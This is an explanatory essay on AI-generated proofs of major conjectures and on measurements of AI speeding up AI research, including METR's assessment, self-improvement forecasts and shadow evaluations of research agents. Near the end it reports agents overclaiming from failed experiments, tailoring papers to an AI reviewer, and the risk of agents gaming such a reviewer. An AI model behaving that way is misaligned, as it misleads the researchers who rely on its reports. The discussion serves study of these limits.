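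The most detailed guide so far is a 265-page draft that Rubinstein (2026) links to in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, and the second version appeared two days after the proof. The draft deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates. It proves the estimates, for suitable primes, from published theorems, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can see how the conclusion would follow from those thirteen statements but has to accept them on the basis of the Lean code, and so learns more than the fact that the theorem is true but is still far from understanding why.

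For the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists have the code but not yet a paper or lectures explaining the proof, and this is a bigger obstacle to understanding it than the code's length. Anthropic had earlier used Claude to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean, as TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports. Number theorists understand that theorem well because they have had Andrew Wiles's 129-page paper of 1995 and thirty years of lectures on it. A different proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a human mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, might fill the gap, but by his own account his 940-page manuscript is far from ready, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

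Knowing the result is still useful. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for prime numbers that never makes a mistake if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. A later version of the test takes about 106,000 simple calculations for a 100-digit number. Alpöge's method also proves the generalized hypothesis in the form this test needs, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof. Many other theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption.

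### Four colours

Mathematicians had argued about a similar case half a century earlier. In 1852 Francis Guthrie guessed that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, which people followed and accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with more than a thousand hours of computer time. Their argument goes like this:

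1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them.
2. That map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of countries.
3. For each arrangement, a computer showed that any map containing it can do with four colours if all smaller maps can.
4. So the smallest map that needs five colours does not exist.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the whole computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. He argued that people had to trust the computer, so the theorem rested partly on something like experimental evidence. Later work addressed much of the worry about errors. Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in the 1990s that still used a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof checker verified every step. But nobody could give a short reason why four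 colours are enough.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, thought the dispute had never been mainly about errors. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he wrote that mathematicians had little doubt that the four-colour theorem was true, but they also wanted to understand the proof. He argued that people should think about progress by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems.

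Thurston had learned this partly from his own success. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and within a few years other mathematicians had largely left the subject. He thought he had given them results without enough background to think about the subject for themselves. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and others used it to prove a great deal.

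Kempe's mistaken proof supports Thurston's view. Heawood used its central idea to prove that five colours are always enough, and Appel and Haken relied on it too. Mathematicians thus gained a good deal of understanding from a wrong proof, whereas the correct one mostly made them certain of the result. But Thurston's argument is about what people want from mathematics, so it gives mathematicians a reason to be dissatisfied with the Lean code without suggesting that machines will stop proving theorems.

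People also understood Appel and Haken's proof better than they have so far understood Claude's. Anyone could follow its four steps, and the computer filled in only the thousands of cases in the third. Most of the reasoning behind the Riemann proof is still unfamiliar to the people who study it, including the man who released it.

### A conjecture that people can follow

Another AI proof from the same month had human readers from the start. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. A variable's influence is roughly how much flipping it changes the value on average. They conjectured that if the value varies appreciably, at least one variable must have a fair amount of influence. The guaranteed amount depends on the polynomial's degree but not on the number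 of variables.

The conjecture doesn't apply to the average of a million random bits, because that average is almost always very close to one half and so hardly varies. The average is therefore not a counterexample, even though its degree is 1 and each bit has an influence of only a millionth.

Aaronson and Ambainis cared about this because a polynomial describes the chance that a quantum computer answers yes after reading some of its input. If the conjecture holds, an ordinary computer can find the most influential bit, read it, and repeat until the remaining bits barely matter. It can then estimate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without reading vastly more of the data than the quantum computer does.

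In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal Claude model. The proof shows that for a polynomial of degree d, some variable has an influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and human experts have gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, at MIT and Stanford, had already written an exposition.

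Aaronson himself had not yet understood the proof when he wrote. He knew on excellent grounds that his conjecture was true, but he depended on other people for the reason, like the child who has heard that faulty wiring burned down the house. Unlike the child, he had the background to follow the explanation and now had one to read. So a proof is not unintelligible just because an AI produced it. The experts could absorb this one quickly because many had spent years on special cases of the problem, whereas few people know all the parts of number theory that the Riemann proof draws on.

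### A sign error and a misplaced zero

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI tested the readers of mathematics on a larger scale by releasing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computing per result.

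About 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers without code because of a sign error. The error shows why a plausible paper is not yet knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the model lacked understanding, since mathematicians make sign errors too. Three withdrawals out of 722 papers don't give an error rate, because people had read very few of the other papers without code.

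Lean code doesn't settle the matter by itself either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy

$a^n + b^n = c^n \qquad (n \ge 3)$

But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, so the error would be noticed. A statement that could be proved but didn't match the intended theorem would be more dangerous. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

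A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two different proofs. If so, someone who studied the paper would learn the reasoning of one proof while relying on a computer check of another.

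Some of the papers are also extremely hard to read. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, said it read like the work of someone on psychedelics. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found that the proof centred on a completely new and bizarre code, and still thought a more natural proof might exist. A day after the release, almost no one understood any of the new proofs.

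A short argument can explain just as little. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a formula, found by Claude, that refutes the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample "tells us essentially nothing". Anyone patient enough can check the algebra and still not know why such a function exists.

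A missing explanation is more obvious when the answer is unexpected. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps, and many computer scientists were confident that the best possible exponent was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4, a result Aaronson (2026) discusses in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Someone who reads that sentence knows the answer to a question that had been open since the 1960s, but not why the answer is 9/4.

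### Does Claude understand its proof?

There is a fairly good case that Claude has an explanatory grasp of the Riemann proof. Hills says that someone who understands an explanation should be able to put it in other words and apply it to similar cases. Claude helped rewrite the proof in a small fraction of its original length, and the argument also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It's hard to see how a model could find the right length for a new kind of chain just by matching familiar patterns.

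However, people took part in all of this, and some of the shortening may have been routine removal of duplicated code. The incomplete guide is weak evidence for the other side, since two days is very little time to explain a proof of this size.

A better test would be to change the problem and ask what happens to the proof. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that shares one of the zeta function's main symmetries but has zeros in places the Riemann hypothesis would rule out, so any correct proof of the hypothesis must fail for their function. Someone who understands why the hypothesis is true should be able to say which step fails, and why. Mathematicians could ask both Claude and one another that question.

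Moshkovitz tried something similar with the Unique Games paper. She asked OpenAI's Astra for a reasonable statement of what one component of the proof achieves, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. This is some evidence that Astra could work out how the parts fitted together, although a different model wrote the proof.

Aaronson (2026) made fun of the sceptics in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. "Stochastic parrot" is a 2021 phrase for a language model that strings words together without understanding them. The joke is a good reply to anyone who thinks that such models can only repeat what they have read, but not to Searle, who would expect a program to be able to prove theorems without understanding what they mean.

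### Where people were still needed

Penrose expected machines to lack the insight with which mathematicians see that something must be true. If original mathematics at the highest level required such insight, it was reasonable to expect a machine to fail on the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude succeeded. Penrose's position could still apply to the axioms. Two of the programs that checked the proof have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, but that result assumes set theory. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so somebody has to accept its axioms without a proof from within the system. People chose Lean's axioms, and Penrose could say that choosing them took insight. That would be a much smaller role for insight than he had in mind, and mathematicians may trust their axioms largely because nobody has found a contradiction.

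The recent proofs better fit the middle position, which holds that in fields with quick feedback, machines can do well without understanding. Lean provides such feedback because it can reject a bad step within seconds. Yudkowsky makes the same point in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, where he says the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. *Understanding AI* instead raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

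But the middle position also implies that machines without understanding will be poor at forming new concepts, and the strange code in the Unique Games proof looks like a new concept. A defender can say that Claude and OpenAI's model must have had some understanding, or that a very large search produced a concept nobody else finds natural. The second answer becomes less plausible each time experts find they can use an AI's idea.

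People selected the 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model, and Alpöge picked both the Riemann hypothesis and the approach Claude started from. These cases are therefore poor evidence about whether a machine could choose problems well.

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a narrower kind of success. An elliptic curve has an equation such as

$y^2 = x^3 - 2$

and mathematicians look for points on it whose coordinates are fractions. One is (3, 5). The tangent to the curve there meets the curve again at a point with x = 129/100 and y = 383/1000, apart from the sign of y, and repeating the construction gives infinitely many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to produce all the others in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. For this curve it is 1.

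People had needed eighteen years for their last improvement to the record rank, which stood at 29. Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31 in August 2026, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude took only days to beat the old record. Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li reached at least 32 in October, according to an announcement by the mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026).

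An article in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, treated this race in November as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. They also left open the question mathematicians most want to answer, whether ranks can grow without limit. A curve of rank 32 shows only that any limit must be at least 32.

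This is what we would expect if machines were strong at searching and weaker at finding reasons. But it is risky to rely much on a problem remaining unsolved. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see a proof even of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result that OpenAI's model proved in October. About six weeks later Claude proved the full hypothesis, which Keating called "several orders of magnitude more shocking" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026).

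## What measurements of AI's work on AI show

By 2026, AI systems were doing a good deal of the research that produces better AI systems, though people still chose most of the problems. Researchers have begun to measure how much this speeds up progress and whether AI can take over the rest.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

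Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would be unlikely to have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long, so the fixes did not really save four years of work.

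In March Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the gain were really fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools and have its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The article considers this very unlikely. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such gains.

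Experiments avoid the problem of self-reports. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the 52-fold result is not a reason to expect the same gain on a real training run.

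In a more ambitious experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. A strong model supervised by a weak one normally does worse than if it were trained on correct answers, and the agents tried to close that gap. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of it in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

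Anthropic thinks people are still better at judging which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end. To measure this, it collected 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

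It is not very hard to beat someone at a moment chosen because they went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with win rates of 64 and 20 percent would win 42 percent overall. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models faced the same moments.

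OpenAI has made similar claims. In July it announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes the models and their safety tests, does not mention this.

### Two years of progress in one

Outsiders rarely get to check such claims. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described even a partial view of the companies' work on self-improving AI as rare. METR got a much closer look at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when its researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

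METR relied mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up, so it could not explain the change. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, guessing about 80 percent.

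The change is hard to see from outside because some of the best models are unreleased, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. The internal models rule out that explanation.

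Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 25 percent higher than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would be 1.5-fold instead of 1.9-fold. Overall, METR estimates an acceleration of about twofold for well-specified tasks, but considers anything from 1.3-fold to threefold plausible.

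In informal polls in October, employees with access to the best internal model reported working about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by as much. The polls may still be consistent with the twofold estimate. If AI did half of a 100-hour project 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 54 hours, an overall speedup of about 1.8 times.

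Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but without that evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the removed evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

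METR also compared what it had seen with the risk report Anthropic published in August. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

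The loop in Good's argument still depended on people. Anthropic's researchers used their models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish, the report concludes that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

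### Superhuman researchers in 2027

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project changed their predictions within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

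This was an abrupt change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, then gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI by itself now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. A quick calculation gives the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, AI adds about 0.7. The same calculation with METR's outer limits of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.24 and 2.6, so the estimate is very uncertain even if the 80 percent is right.

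They stress that speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Research also needs chips, and a researcher who can write an experiment five times as fast may still have to wait for a machine to run it.

Their post applies several methods to the question of when the superhuman researcher will arrive:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
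| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's usefulness per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only simulated futures in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

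These dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. They rely heavily on recent figures from one company, and some of those figures are the self-reports that METR considers very weak evidence.

The earliest date has another weakness. Even on Kokotajlo's settings, the chance in the full model that AI would speed up progress this much by November was less than 4 percent. Lifland and colleagues then discarded the simulated futures that did not match this speedup and made a forecast from the rest. That is reasonable if the model is sound and something unlikely happened. But the surprise may also mean the model is wrong, in which case the remaining futures may be no better a guide than the discarded ones. The forecasters consider several possible faults in the model without settling on one.

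In the typical remaining future, AI already had the research judgement of a median researcher by September 2026, and much depends on whether that is true.

Others who accept METR's findings are more cautious. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning.

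### How strong the loop would have to be

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but without runaway self-improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simple loop shows what such a number means. Suppose that people alone would improve AI by 10 points over some period, and that each point of improvement lets AI add another r points. The first 10 points then bring 10r more, those bring 10r², and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

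$10\,(1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots) = \dfrac{10}{1-r}$

At r = 1, each improvement leads to another of the same size, and the loop can continue without people. A loop five to ten times too weak to sustain itself therefore has an r between 0.1 and 0.2. With that much help from AI, the 10 points become 11.1 to 12.5.

How much AI already adds to progress is the weakest input to such an estimate. Naam argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, but he published on 27 September, more than five weeks before METR described Anthropic's unreleased models. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, the simple loop has an r of 0.41 and would need to be only 2.4 times as strong for r to reach 1. METR's lower limit gives an r of 0.19, close to the top of Naam's range, and its upper limit gives 0.62. METR's evidence therefore suggests that Naam's estimate is too low but does not rule it out.

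If r stayed at 0.41, AI research would continue at 1.7 times the pace people could manage alone and would get no faster. An explosion would require r to rise as AI improves, and it may be rising. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that in May AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2, which corresponds to an r of 0.17. If that is right, r more than doubled in six months.

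Naam also argues, like Thorstad, that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Both would lower r. In Ord's equation, λ and β describe the same opposing effects of effort and difficulty, and the acceleration so far shows only that effort has outpaced difficulty at one company for about a year. Naam admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that everyone needs better data.

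His chart of the loop's strength uses a model from the Elasticity Institute. Kirgis and colleagues note that the institute's report on the economics of self-improvement distinguishes a speed-up in "narrow" capabilities from one in "broad" capabilities. This matters because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and AI could improve very quickly at those and still be unable to run a research project.

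### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether it could, using a method they call "shadow evaluation":

1. The authors of an unpublished paper hand over its main research question, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An AI agent has six days to answer the question and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. It gets $3,000 of credits for running the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web.
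3. The original authors, who have worked on the question for months, grade the result as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

Because the original paper is not public, the agent cannot look up the answer or have learned it in training. Kirgis and colleagues ran the test twice with Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect that a table of data has changed in ways that make an AI model's predictions unreliable. The authors rejected both papers.

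| | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Early exploration | Settled on a method after 5 hours, having planned 42 | Tried and dropped six approaches in 14 hours |
| Model credits used | Just over a third | About 40 percent |
| References in the agent's paper and in the authors' | 16 and 52 | 36 and 69 |

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and put together complete papers, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers who wrote the original papers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

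The agents handled early failures badly. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One agent tried and failed to detect changed data, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

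A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose an idea is good, but the test has only a 30 percent chance of showing it. An agent that gives up after one failure will discard the good idea 70 percent of the time. Three independent tests would reduce that to 34 percent. The agents could have run more tests, since both finished with more than half of their model credits unused.

Each agent could also send its paper to a second AI that had seen only the finished text, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by making smaller claims and adding caveats. The original authors complained that the resulting papers were extremely hard to read, and one called the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

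Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software to check whether the first set-up had caused the problems. This agent did better at finding real data to work with, but it made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, which left no money for the model for the remaining time of nearly 100 hours.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. No person attempted either question in six days, so the study does not show how much worse the agents were than a good researcher in the same position. The agents also had to hand in a paper, although "I found nothing worth publishing" might have been the best answer. Some members of the team acknowledge that they were known for doubting that AI will soon improve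 itself into superintelligence, and the team released reviews and logs so that others could check its interpretation.

Conference reviewers disagree a great deal too. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again. But the papers discussed here were nowhere near the borderline, and the reviewers describe serious faults in them.

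The bigger reason for caution is which models the study covered. It came out on 10 August and did not cover the internal models behind METR's findings, one of which finished training as late as September or October. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model, because the company had deliberately limited what the model could do in advanced AI research. The study is therefore good evidence about Opus 4.8 but weaker evidence about the AI Anthropic was using by the end of the year.

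### Tasks that a computer can mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay from November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. All three had worked on the shadow evaluations. Their view fits the middle position, which holds that machines do well where feedback comes quickly and badly where they have to rely on judgement. The autumn's mathematical proofs and most of what METR measured were tasks with checkable answers.

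Some tasks can be hard to classify as open-ended or verifiable. Anthropic describes the experiment with weak and strong models as an open-ended research project, since the agents designed every experiment themselves. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the verifiable tasks, because the agents could measure their progress against a fixed score. Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. In one of these tasks, Claude had to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. The method was left open, but success would be easy to recognize because the crashes would stop. Neither of the rejected papers had as clear a test of success.

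The important factors are probably how good the signal of success is and how soon it arrives. On that view, research tasks lie on a continuum rather than on two sides of a chasm, ranging from research that produces a score every hour to questions such as which new field will be important in ten years.

A self-improvement loop may not need much open-ended research. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI's progress depends on the kind of open-ended research they tested. If most of it doesn't, agents that cannot write a good conference paper could still make the next model much better.

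People would then limit the pace of work wherever their judgement was still needed. Anthropic has already run into this problem with code, which Claude now writes faster than people can review. An automated reviewer helps, and the company found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. It would have missed the other two thirds, which is a reason to keep human reviewers for now.

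### A lack of understanding, or of practice

The rejected papers look like the failures that critics of machine understanding predict. A researcher who understands an experiment well knows what it would have shown if the idea had been right, so she can tell whether the idea failed or the test was too small. The agents often acted as if they couldn't tell the difference.

Yet the AI reviewer made almost the same objection as Nguyen, noting that poor results from six hand-made measures did not show that nothing better was possible. So the system as a whole could recognise the mistake but did not act on it. Similarly, the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them. Many human researchers are also better at finding flaws in other people's work than at giving up a project of their own.

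Some of the failures have more ordinary explanations. The agents learned from text by people, who need days to revise a paper, and may not have realised how much they could do in the hours they had left. Over several days they lost track of instructions because their software kept condensing the record of earlier work. They also ignored length limits, and it is hard to blame this on a failure to understand what nine pages are. The researchers disagree about the main cause. Some call it a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to revise their first beliefs.

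More training could close the gap if the agents got reliable feedback on their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it is easier to judge research than to produce it, so the AI reviewer, if reliable, could be used to reward agents for better decisions. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Researchers could test the reviewer by giving it 50 good unpublished papers and 50 bad ones. Even if it proved fairly accurate, agents might learn to write whatever it rates highly instead of making better decisions. One of the rejected papers already included a 40-line passage that argued with imaginary reviewers.

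If such training worked, the most telling result would be how far the improvement spread. If agents practised on hundreds of questions about language models and also became better at abandoning dead ends in robotics or chip design, that would suggest an ordinary gap that practice can close. If they improved only on questions like those they had practised, Chollet could say that the developers had trained a narrow skill, and critics would have better grounds for saying that the agents lacked explanatory grasp.

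To test the agents' reasons directly, the researchers could tell an agent halfway through a project that one of its data sets was faulty. An agent that understood why it had dropped each idea would go back to the ones that deserved another chance. One that had only recorded "failed" beside each idea would have to start again or carry on as before. The researchers should give graduate students the same news in the same week, because people also find it hard to return to an idea they have given up.
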